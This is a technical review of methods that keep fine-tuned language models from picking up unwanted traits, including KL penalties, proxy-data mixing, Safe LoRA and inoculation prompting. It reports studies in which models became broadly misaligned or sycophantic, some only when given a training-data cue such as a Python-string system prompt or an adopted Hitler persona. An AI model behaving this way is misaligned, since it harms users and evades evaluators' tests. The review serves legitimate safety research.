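Mixing and the KL penalty used the same 300 or so examples, yet mixing slightly reduced alignment in the medical experiment while the KL penalty preserved much of it. Azarbal and colleagues say mixing failed because the model overfit, learning to reproduce the proxy answers without keeping the general behaviour they were meant to represent.

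The gradients suggest a further reason. Let $z_v$ be the score a model gives to token $v$ before it converts scores into probabilities. For a written answer whose next token is $y$, the slope of the ordinary training loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = \pi_\theta(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the written token and 0 for all others. For the KL penalty, in the order that gives the simpler formula, it is

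$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta_0}\|\pi_\theta)}{\partial z_v} = \pi_\theta(v) - \pi_{\theta_0}(v).$$

Suppose the reference model would open a certain reply with "Sure" 30% of the time, and the written answer opens with "Sure". Mixing pushes up the score for "Sure" with a strength of 0.7 from the first step, before the model has drifted at all, so it partly trains the model on the wording of the 300 written answers. The KL penalty has zero slope until the model drifts, so it acts only when there is something to correct.

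This explanation depends on who wrote the answers. If the reference model had written them, mixing them in would have been a form of KL penalty, and a commenter on the study raised a similar point. Some of the advantage may therefore come from using the reference model's own answers rather than from the penalty. When the researchers simply mixed in safety examples, a more varied set also worked better than the original one.

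The medical experiment also suits a KL penalty unusually well, because it rewards a model for keeping everything it learns within one subject. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) used nine setups in which the model had to learn one trait everywhere, such as answering in French, without learning another, such as misalignment. On average, a KL penalty on neutral prompts performed worst of the four existing methods they tried, even with the best of three strengths chosen for each setup. The penalty held back the model's learning to answer in French as well as its misalignment.

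### Distance in meaning

The proxy data best protected behaviours that resembled their examples. In the arithmetic experiment, only corrections about greatest common divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong answers on that topic. Corrections about more distant subjects did not, so correctly identifying the problem as sycophancy was not enough to prevent it.

Azarbal and colleagues tested this with a toy task. They taught a small Gemma model a rule that gave a colour for any combination of a point and a word. The words came from seven categories, including foods, animals, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings of characters. They then fine-tuned the model on positive emotions alone, with the colours swapped. It learned the swap, and its accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

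When one word from another category was added to the training data, accuracy usually recovered on that word and little else. With five words from a single category, accuracy also recovered on other words in that category, and when the five were foods, animals, objects or actions, it recovered in other categories too. Accuracy on negative emotions recovered slowly, and adding them rarely helped other categories. They are close in meaning to the positive emotions whose colours had changed, so the model may have had trouble distinguishing the two.

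Accuracy on random strings recovered fastest, with a single example restoring much of what was lost. This looks like an effect of their distance from the changed category, but the random strings had also followed a different colour rule from the start, which may have made them easier to separate. The researchers call their evidence on distance anecdotal, and a task about coloured points is very different from honesty or tone. Still, the evidence gives a developer reason to worry most about behaviour that resembles the new task but isn't part of it. For the bank that trains a model to write formal letters to customers, that might be how the model talks to a customer who has made a mistake.

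### What Safe LoRA's direction contains

Safe LoRA needs no proxy data. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract the weights of a base model from those of its aligned version, layer by layer:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

After fine-tuning, they take the adapter's change to a layer, $\Delta W$, and multiply it by

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|_F},$$

where $\|V\|_F$ is the overall size of $V$. This strengthens the parts of the change that lie along directions that alignment training altered a lot, relative to the rest. If the cosine between $\Delta W$ and $C\,\Delta W$ is below a threshold, the layer gets the projected change in place of the original. Llama-2-7B-Chat needed this in about 11% of its layers and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in up to 35%.

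$V$ reflects all the training that turned the base model into the assistant, so in principle Safe LoRA could protect traits nobody has listed. Hsu and colleagues tested it for harmful answers and stock refusal phrases, where it did well, and for general usefulness, but they did not test it for sycophancy.

Azarbal and colleagues offer a hypothesis about why the projection failed in their arithmetic experiment. Alignment training teaches models to refuse but presumably also makes them more sycophantic, so the difference between an assistant and its base model may be a good direction for preserving refusal but not for preventing sycophancy. Projecting onto that direction could then preserve the sycophancy the developer wants to prevent. They didn't test this, and their evidence comes from one small model. A simple test would be to apply the projection to a model that has become both less willing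 to refuse and more sycophantic, and see which of the two changes it reverses.

### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Protection can also look complete because the test prompts resemble the protective examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied three ways to prevent or repair emergent misalignment: mixing bad data with good conversations, training on good conversations afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three gave low rates of misalignment on the usual open questions, often close to zero. The researchers then asked the same questions with a cue from the training data.

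In the mixing experiment, the training data combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with this prompt and under 0.4% without it. GPT-4.1 reached 31.2% with the prompt. With the cue, the models went beyond writing bad code and showed the same broad misalignment as models trained without any protection.

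Later training on good conversations worked much better. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o's rate with the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, still several times its rate without that prompt. Most developers would probably accept a rate that small if they knew about it.

After inoculation prompting, prompts that would be hard to guess still triggered the unwanted behaviour. The researchers used a dataset in which 90 harmless answers about personal tastes matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. A model trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same format as those examples. The researchers then trained new models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". These models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did when given the training prompt again. They also took on the persona in a substantial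 share of answers when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

In the original experiment, models fine-tuned to write insecure code for users who had asked for it, for example to teach a class, had seemed unaffected. But when Dubiński and colleagues added similar classroom wording to the test questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

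Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, explain the pattern as a false association. In a training set that mixes bad legal advice with general good examples, every prompt that mentions a legal problem has a bad answer, so the model can learn to behave badly whenever a legal problem comes up, whatever the user asks. Adding more general good examples can't break this link, because none of them mention a legal problem. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, even found cases where adding clean data made a hidden trait stronger.

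Mai and Kaczér tried to break the link by copying sentences about the user's situation from the training prompts and attaching them to good examples on other subjects. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers when a general question followed one sentence about the user's situation. All three versions with good examples used the same number of good examples.

| Protection | Security | Legal | Medical |
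|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| General good examples | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Half with a sentence from everyday chats | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| Half with a sentence from the training data | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

General good examples had reduced misalignment to between 1.9% and 5.6% on the standard test questions, which lacked the extra sentence. A developer who used only those questions would have thought the problem nearly solved.

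The third row gives the most reason to hope that protecting a short list of behaviours can protect others. Sentences from everyday chats removed most of the remaining misalignment, although they had nothing to do with security, law or medicine. The good examples protected subjects they never mentioned, but only once they had the right form. The method still covers only the kinds of cue that its sentences supply, and Mai and Kaczér tested it on one model.

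Neither study tested a divergence penalty. Dubiński and colleagues left out KL penalties because developers don't commonly use them in production against this problem. A penalty computed on ordinary conversations might fail in the same way, since it would never compare the original and fine-tuned models on a request for a Python string. But it might do better, because it uses the original model's whole output distribution rather than one written answer per prompt.

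### A test that would settle the matter

To test whether protecting one behaviour protects others, one group of researchers could fine-tune a model while constraining a single behaviour, such as refusal, and a different group could decide what else to measure. Tang and colleagues did about half of this by suppressing one trait and measuring another, but they chose refusal themselves and did not examine honesty, calibration or tone.

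Different people should design and test a guard because its designers have a good idea of which behaviours it will protect. They tend to test those behaviours, and they may tune the guard until the results improve. An outside group could settle its list of test behaviours before training starts and keep it private until the models are final. It should also report the results for each behaviour separately.

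The comparison would also need a control model trained with an equally strong constraint on something irrelevant, like Nadaf's random subspace, to rule out protection that comes only from slower learning. If a model with a constraint on refusal did better than this control on most of the outsiders' tests, protecting a short list of behaviours would be a reasonable defence.

The outsiders shouldn't know which behaviour the first group constrained, but they should see the training data. Without it, they would be unlikely to guess that the test should include a request for a Python string or a mention of a legal problem.

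## How far a divergence penalty reaches and what it costs

Developers most often calculate a divergence penalty on the new task's own prompts. In recent experiments, such penalties greatly reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The same penalty stopped one model from learning one task at all but slightly helped it learn another.

No theorem guarantees the penalty's effect on unrelated questions. Pinsker's bound applies only to prompts on which someone has measured the divergence. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly bounds how much performance a model can lose on an old task, but this bound also requires knowing the divergence on text from that task. According to the study, a penalty on the current task's prompts can prevent forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old data.

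The two-parameter model shows what can go wrong. Unprotected training on the input $(1,1)$ led to the update $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the penalty covers only that same input, the problem becomes

$$\min_{d_1, d_2}\; (d_1 + d_2 - 1)^2 + \lambda\,(d_1 + d_2)^2,$$

and gradient descent finds $d_1 = d_2 = \frac{1}{2(1+\lambda)}$. With $\lambda = 1$, refusal and correction each change by 0.25, half as much as before, but the model also learns only half the task. Stopping training early would have the same result. The spare third parameter doesn't help either, because the harmful and harmless updates have the same effect on the training input. A language model's answer has many features, so a penalty on task prompts could do better by preserving those the task doesn't need to change.

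### Predicting what a model forgets

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting. They taught a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and to recognise clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. The digit task has many correct solutions, since any even digit counts as a correct answer for a picture of a 4.

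In the small network, a curve based on divergence on the digit task explained almost all the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). Lambert quotes this figure, but $R^2$ was 0.71 when Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use.

In the small network, KL divergence with the reference model first was the best predictor. KL divergence in the usual order came close, at 0.93, and total variation distance scored 0.80. Measures of how far the parameters or hidden states had moved scored between 0.34 and 0.58, which supports the argument for penalising changes in outputs.

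They also lowered the divergence on purpose. For each picture, they calculated the label probabilities closest to the original network's that would always produce a correct label. Training on labels drawn from these probabilities gave the best balance of learning and forgetting, ahead of reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it comes from a three-layer network that classifies pictures.

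Reinforcement learning tends to find such solutions without being told to. Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer to a prompt with probability $p(S)$, where $S$ is the set of correct answers. Among all the distributions that are always correct, the one with the smallest divergence from the reference is

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(S)} \ \text{ for } y \in S, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \ln\frac{1}{p(S)}.$$

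Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the solution closest to the original model among those the model can represent. This solution keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. If nine tenths of a model's correct answers were polite before training, nine tenths are polite afterwards. Supervised training on someone else's answers has no such tendency, so it can change the model's manner while correcting its mistakes.

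In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. They then tested each model on the other tasks, on harder mathematics and on two safety datasets. The correlation between divergence and the average loss on these tests was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation. Some individual results went against this trend.

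| Model | Training | Divergence on the new task | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Supervised, general knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Supervised, instructions | 25.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Supervised, general knowledge | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Reinforcement learning, Countdown | 70.6 | −0.6 |

The supervised runs in the table used correct answers that the original model had written. Even so, the Qwen model lost 14 points on other tasks after diverging only slightly on its training task. Llama diverged far more on Countdown and lost no points on other tasks, though divergences are hard to compare across tasks because answer lengths differ.

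Both studies measured mostly skills. Of the six benchmarks Shenfeld and colleagues used for language models, TruthfulQA came closest to testing honesty. Chen and colleagues averaged their safety results with their other results. In their comparison of chat replies, supervised training on Countdown cut Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against GPT-4 from 41.6% to zero, while reinforcement learning left it at 42.0%. A model that never wins has probably stopped writing usable replies, which is a much cruder failure than a change of character.

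A correlation also doesn't show that adding a penalty would prevent forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty when they trained language models with reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues trained with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and with no penalty, and the balance between learning and forgetting was about the same, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They conclude that reinforcement learning protects old skills mainly because the model trains on its own current answers. That left little forgetting for the penalty to prevent, so it might still matter in supervised fine-tuning, where forgetting was severe.

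### Several guards on the same flawed data

Kaczér and colleagues tested the penalty in supervised fine-tuning and compared it with other safeguards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one epoch on 5,400 flawed answers about code, law, medicine or security. They then asked it the eight open questions from the insecure-code experiment, each in three formats. A smaller judge model scored the answers much as before.

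They calculated the KL penalty only on the training data, with a coefficient of 0.1. A second guard added 5% of ordinary safe examples to the data, which they selected with the help of models they had deliberately misaligned on the other subjects. For each candidate example $e$ they calculated

$$s(e) = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{misaligned}}(e) - L_{\text{aligned}}(e)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(e) + \varepsilon},$$

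where $L$ is the average loss per token and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps very short answers from dominating. A high score means that the misaligned models find the good answer much less likely than the aligned model does. They removed refusals from the top of the ranking, because these had made the trained models less coherent. The remaining guards were steering with an "evil" persona vector and inoculation prompting.

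Each cell in the table contains two percentages of misaligned answers, the first for unrelated questions and the second for new questions about the training subject. Kaczér and colleagues wanted the second figure to stay high, because the flawed answers stood in for any narrow behaviour a customer might want to teach.

| Guard | Code | Law | Medicine | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 / 51.60 | 25.29 / 22.73 | 19.75 / 51.73 | 26.25 / 16.83 |
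| KL penalty | 0.38 / 25.69 | 2.21 / 8.73 | 1.58 / 35.77 | 2.04 / 6.57 |
| Selected safe examples | 0.30 / 52.80 | 0.79 / 21.73 | 1.48 / 52.35 | 1.26 / 18.23 |
| Persona steering | 0.08 / 51.28 | 1.00 / 3.93 | 0.17 / 29.67 | 1.75 / 6.17 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.92 / 53.17 | 16.46 / 18.07 | 9.75 / 52.47 | 17.88 / 14.67 |

The KL penalty removed over 90% of the misalignment on unrelated questions in all four subjects, although it never compared the models on those questions. A penalty on task prompts can therefore affect answers to very different prompts. The size of the effect is less impressive than it looks, since Kaczér and colleagues chose the coefficient partly because it achieved a 90% reduction. The models also stayed coherent, with at most 2.25% of their answers to unrelated questions incoherent under the penalty, compared with 11% to 23% without a guard. Coherence matters because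 an incoherent answer doesn't count as misaligned, so a guard could appear to work by making a model incoherent.

The penalty weakened learning of the narrow task, halving the rate of flawed code and cutting flawed legal answers by more than half. Selected safe examples did not have this drawback, and Kaczér and colleagues recommend them as the best guard overall, although 11% to 15% of the resulting models' answers to unrelated questions were incoherent.

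However, selecting those examples requires models that have already gone wrong in a known way, whereas the KL penalty needs no example of what to avoid. The examples worked on code even though the misaligned models had trained only on the three kinds of advice, so the method carries over from one subject to another. But it selects answers that distinguish broadly harmful models from good ones, and there is no particular reason to expect those answers to protect calibration or a sense of humour.

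Model size also changed the ranking of the methods. On Qwen2.5-32B, inoculation prompting worked much better than on the smaller model, cutting misalignment after legal training from 40.83% to 4.50%. The KL penalty cut it to 5.83%. After medical training, misalignment was 2.50% with the KL penalty and 7.89% with the selected examples. Raising the share of safe examples from 5% to 50% brought misalignment below 0.5% in every subject.

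Each of these figures comes from a single training run. Kaczér and colleagues list two results for the smaller model with the KL penalty on legal data, 2.21% and 2.96%, so gaps of about one percentage point between the best guards are weak evidence that one is better than another. The tenfold reductions are too large to dismiss on these grounds.

### Tasks that the penalty blocks

Kaczér and colleagues also tried the guards on harmless tasks. In one, they taught the model new meanings for arithmetic operators. If + and × swap meanings, for example, then 4 + 2 is 8. In another, the model had to find answers to questions in a passage written in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last row is from reinforcement learning on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with randomly selected safe examples.

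| Task | Before training | No guard | KL penalty | Safe examples | Persona steering | Inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | 40.82 | 37.00 | 48.20 | 37.10 | 36.80 | 35.90 |
| + and × swapped | 0.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 36.14 | 34.88 | 34.60 |
| All four operators changed | 0.00 | 37.68 | 0.00 | 38.45 | 39.23 | 38.40 |
| Faroese questions | 0.00 | 41.60 | 44.55 | 40.30 | 48.80 | 43.00 |
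| School mathematics | 66.3 | 90.7 | 87.7 | 91.3 | 38.3 | 91.0 |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the redefined operators. On Faroese it did slightly better than with no guard. The improvement comes from one run, but it is probably not due to chance, because five runs without a guard varied by only about 0.7 points.

The model scored zero on both tasks before training, so a developer can't tell from a low starting score whether the penalty will hinder learning. The tasks probably differed in how improbable the right answers were. A Faroese answer is a phrase from the passage in the prompt, and the model may have given it a reasonable probability without ever producing the exact words. With redefined operators, the model has to write 8 where it had assigned almost all the probability to 6. By the formula for the closest solution, a model that gives the right answer once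 in 10,000 attempts must diverge by at least 9.2 nats to give it every time.

For supervised training, we can also work out the best compromise at each token. Let $d$ be the distribution of the next token in the training data. If the reference model comes first in the penalty, the combined loss

$$-\sum_v d(v)\log \pi_\theta(v) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta_0}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

is smallest when

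$$\pi_\theta(v) = \frac{d(v) + \lambda\,\pi_{\theta_0}(v)}{1 + \lambda}.$$

The ideal model is thus a mixture of the data and the reference. If the two agree, the penalty has no effect on the ideal model. If the data allow only one next token and the reference gives it zero probability, the ideal model gives it probability $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is 91% for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 50% for $\lambda = 1$. The chance of getting all ten such tokens right in an answer is 39% for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.1% for $\lambda = 1$.

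This calculation predicts that learning will suffer, but not that the score will be zero at a coefficient of 0.1, since a short sum contains only a few surprising numbers. The training code may have weighted the penalty more heavily than the formula suggests, perhaps by summing it over tokens while averaging the task loss, or one epoch may have been too short. In either case, a developer can get an early warning by measuring how improbable the training answers are under the reference model.

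The reinforcement-learning results are more reliable because they are averages over three runs. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered accuracy in mathematics from 87.7% to 78.3%. At 1.0, accuracy was 61.3%, lower than before training. Persona steering, which had worked very well against misalignment, ruined reinforcement learning.

There are also simpler ways than a penalty to limit change. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master their target task before they become misaligned. Stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. For commercial models whose training can't be stopped partway, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance. Kaczér and colleagues didn't test early stopping. With their penalty, misalignment on unrelated questions fell proportionally more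 than flawed answers on the training subject, which could mean that the penalty was selective or only that it slowed training.

### Personality tests after harmless training

Flawed data are an unusual test, since most developers fine-tune on good examples. *Objective Matters* trained models on ordinary material about mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using six training objectives, including supervised training with a KL penalty. It then measured how likely each model was to choose answers typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, which psychologists call the Dark Triad.

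After ordinary supervised training on 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored higher on these traits. With the KL penalty, the scores showed no statistically significant change at any amount of training, but the model improved less at mathematics. Narcissism was not part of the training problem, so this is the kind of protection a divergence penalty is supposed to provide.

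There are reasons to be careful with this result. The study prints the loss as

$$L_{\text{KL}} = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}),$$

with a minus sign where a penalty needs a plus. Minimising this formula would reward the model for moving away from the reference. It is probably a misprint, because the models trained this way drifted less than the others. But the coefficient was only 0.001, a hundredth of the one Kaczér and colleagues chose. In the mixture formula, that would give the reference model a weight of about 0.1%. It is hard to see how such a weak penalty could keep a personality stable, unless the code summed it over many tokens. The divergence of the finished models would show how much it really restrained them.

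The same models did worse on a jailbreak test when trained on mathematics. Averaged over all amounts of training, jailbreaks succeeded 11.5% of the time with the KL penalty and 8.5% with ordinary supervised training, and the margins of error don't overlap. On the other three datasets, the two methods were about equal. The penalty reportedly did slow the growth in vulnerability during training, which an average over short and long runs could hide. Still, stable scores on narcissism evidently don't guarantee that a model resists jailbreaks as well as it did before.

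They also tested truthfulness, toxic language and gender bias. Most of these scores hardly changed under any objective, so we can't tell whether the penalty would have protected them.

### Early and late penalties

Some side effects can't be predicted even by reading every training example. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's answers that have nothing to do with the trait. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) told a model that it loved a particular animal. They had it continue sequences of numbers or solve school mathematics problems, then removed every example that mentioned the animal. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining examples and measured how likely it was to name that animal when asked for its favourite.

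To prevent this, they used a penalty that fades:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda(t)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta_0}\,\|\,\pi_\theta), \qquad \lambda(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for } t \le \tfrac13,\\ \tfrac32(1 - t) & \text{for } t > \tfrac13. \end{cases}$$

$t$ runs from 0 to 1 over three epochs, so the penalty stays at full strength for the first epoch and then falls steadily to zero. They call this liminal training.

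Averaged over five models, ordinary training on the number sequences raised the probability of naming the animal by 3.0 percentage points, and the fading penalty cut this rise to 0.2. On the mathematics data, the penalty cut the rise from 3.3 points to 0.9, while the average gain in mathematics hardly changed (23.0 points without the penalty, 22.2 with it). Some models differed greatly from these averages. In Gemma-3-4B, the trait rose by 13.3 points without the penalty and 4.1 with it. Llama-3-8B gained 27.5 points in mathematics with the penalty, compared with 34.8 without it.

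Yanagisawa and colleagues then tried a trait that affects the whole answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics solutions in French and tested it on English questions that didn't ask for French. The table compares several schedules with the same maximum strength and gives the share of French answers averaged over the whole training run.

| Penalty | Answers in French (%) | Mathematics score (%) |
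|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5 | 29.3 |
| None | 74.6 | 59.1 |
| Full strength for one epoch, then fading | 5.5 | 51.8 |
| First epoch only | 7.3 | 56.4 |
| Constant | 4.3 | 38.2 |
| Rising from zero | 4.3 | 41.2 |
| Last epoch only | 39.1 | 42.0 |

With a penalty in the first epoch alone, the model gained most of the improvement in mathematics and used little French. Two epochs after the penalty ended, it still hadn't picked up the habit of answering in French, although every training answer was in French. The constant penalty prevented French just as well but took 18 points off the mathematics score. Part of the improvement in mathematics may come from the model learning to put its answer in the required format, which would be easier to keep under a penalty than a new method of reasoning.

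The late penalty was by far the worst at preventing French, with a rate of 39.1%. The comparison is slightly unfair because that figure includes two epochs of training before the penalty began, so the finished model may have used less French. The late penalty's mathematics score is a clearer disadvantage, at 42.0% compared with 56.4% for a penalty in the first epoch alone.

Nobody knows why an early penalty works so well. Yanagisawa and colleagues suggest several mechanisms but tested none of them. Perhaps the model learns to fit the data without the trait while the penalty is on, and there is little pressure to change that solution later.

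Early stopping didn't work here because training usually stopped near the end of the first epoch, after the models had acquired the animal preferences. Without a penalty, the Qwen model answered over 90% of questions in French within 100 steps. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found the opposite order for misalignment, which appeared after the task was learned. A developer who relies on early stopping is therefore assuming that the model will learn the task before it develops the unwanted trait.

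A fading penalty works only if its protection lasts after the penalty is gone. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but the misalignment spread after a little further training without the penalty. If that result holds, turning the penalty off after one epoch could be safe for French but unsafe for misalignment. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably pass on misalignment through unrelated data, so their schedule remains untested against it.

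### Choosing the coefficient

Penalty coefficients from one study are of little use in another. The main settings in these experiments were 0.001, 0.05, 0.1 and 1, but the effect of each depends on whether the code sums or averages the divergence over tokens, which model comes first in the formula and how the code scales the probabilities. The divergence itself is easier to compare if researchers report it per token and per answer.

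The right penalty strength also depends on the data. Kaczér and colleagues trained the 7B model at five strengths. Each cell again shows the percentage of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, then to questions on the training subject.

| Coefficient | Code | Law |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.01 / 51.60 | 25.29 / 22.73 |
| 0.01 | 1.08 / 52.50 | 23.50 / 22.10 |
| 0.03 | 0.54 / 50.23 | 18.38 / 19.57 |
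| 0.1 | 0.38 / 25.69 | 2.96 / 9.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 / 7.46 | 0.04 / 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.04 / 5.68 | 0.17 / 0.07 |

On code, a divergence penalty of 0.03 removed 87% of the misalignment on unrelated questions and kept almost all the narrow learning, so the loss of half that learning at 0.1 was largely avoidable. On legal data, the same penalty removed only 27% of the misalignment, so a developer who tuned it on code and reused it for law would have been left with a badly misaligned model.

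Each new dataset therefore needs its own series of runs, including one without a penalty. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried constant penalty coefficients from 0.0001 to 10. As they weakened a very strong penalty, the mathematics score recovered first and began to level off while the unwanted trait was still fairly rare. Weakening the penalty further raised the score only slightly but made the trait much more common. A sensible starting point is the strongest penalty at which the task score has nearly levelled off, which a developer can find without testing for any trait.

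A divergence penalty can leave some behaviours unprotected if the developer chooses its coefficient by testing only a few others. Suppose a developer tries five coefficients and picks the weakest that keeps refusal and accuracy intact. The penalty still applies to every change in the output, but the developer has set its strength to protect only those two behaviours. Preventing an increase in sycophancy might take a penalty ten times as strong. A developer who uses behavioural tests to choose the coefficient should hold back some other tests until the choice is final.

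### Choosing the prompts

*Objective Matters* calculates its penalty on the training data, as do Kaczér and colleagues and Yanagisawa and colleagues. This is convenient, but it puts the penalty in direct conflict with the task. When the reference model assigns the training answers very low probability, as with redefined operators, it makes more sense to compare the models on general prompts instead of task prompts. The conflict remains if the developer wants the new behaviour everywhere, as with the models that Riché and colleagues taught to answer all questions in French.

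The general prompts should include situations that would reveal the unlisted traits, such as a user who insists on a wrong date or asks for sympathy. Some should also contain cues from the training data, since the worst of the conditional misalignment appeared only with such cues. For the bank that wants formal letters, these could be ordinary questions that mention a loan. A penalty on these prompts would discourage a change in honesty, but it would also discourage some of the formality the bank wants, so the bank would have to decide how far the new style should extend.

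A developer can measure how far a penalty reaches by leaving some kinds of prompt out of it. For example, the penalty might cover questions about science and travel but not about health or relationships. If divergence falls nearly as much on the second group as on the first, the protection extends to prompts the penalty doesn't cover. If it doesn't fall on the second group, the developer has found a gap without having to know which trait is changing there. The transcripts with the highest divergence are worth reading, because a handful of them may reveal a trait that nobody thought to test.

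### Traits still untested under a penalty

The largest reductions in misalignment were measured with the eight open questions from the insecure-code experiment. Those questions detected no change in the models Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code, even though discrimination had risen. A KL penalty could remove misaligned answers to those questions and still leave deception higher than before. Nobody seems to have tested models trained with a penalty for all eight EMERGE behaviours.

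Similar gaps exist for most of the traits that changed while refusal held. Azarbal and colleagues tested a KL penalty against agreement with wrong answers, but no published study appears to have tested one against flattery, support for delusions or the loss of sympathy for a bereaved user. Refusal under emotional pressure is another gap, as is calibration, which Yanagisawa and colleagues say they didn't measure comprehensively.

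Kaczér and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could retrain the 7B model at all five penalty strengths and run these tests on each version. The coefficient of 0.03 on insecure code would be especially worth checking, since it seemed to give almost complete protection with almost no downside.
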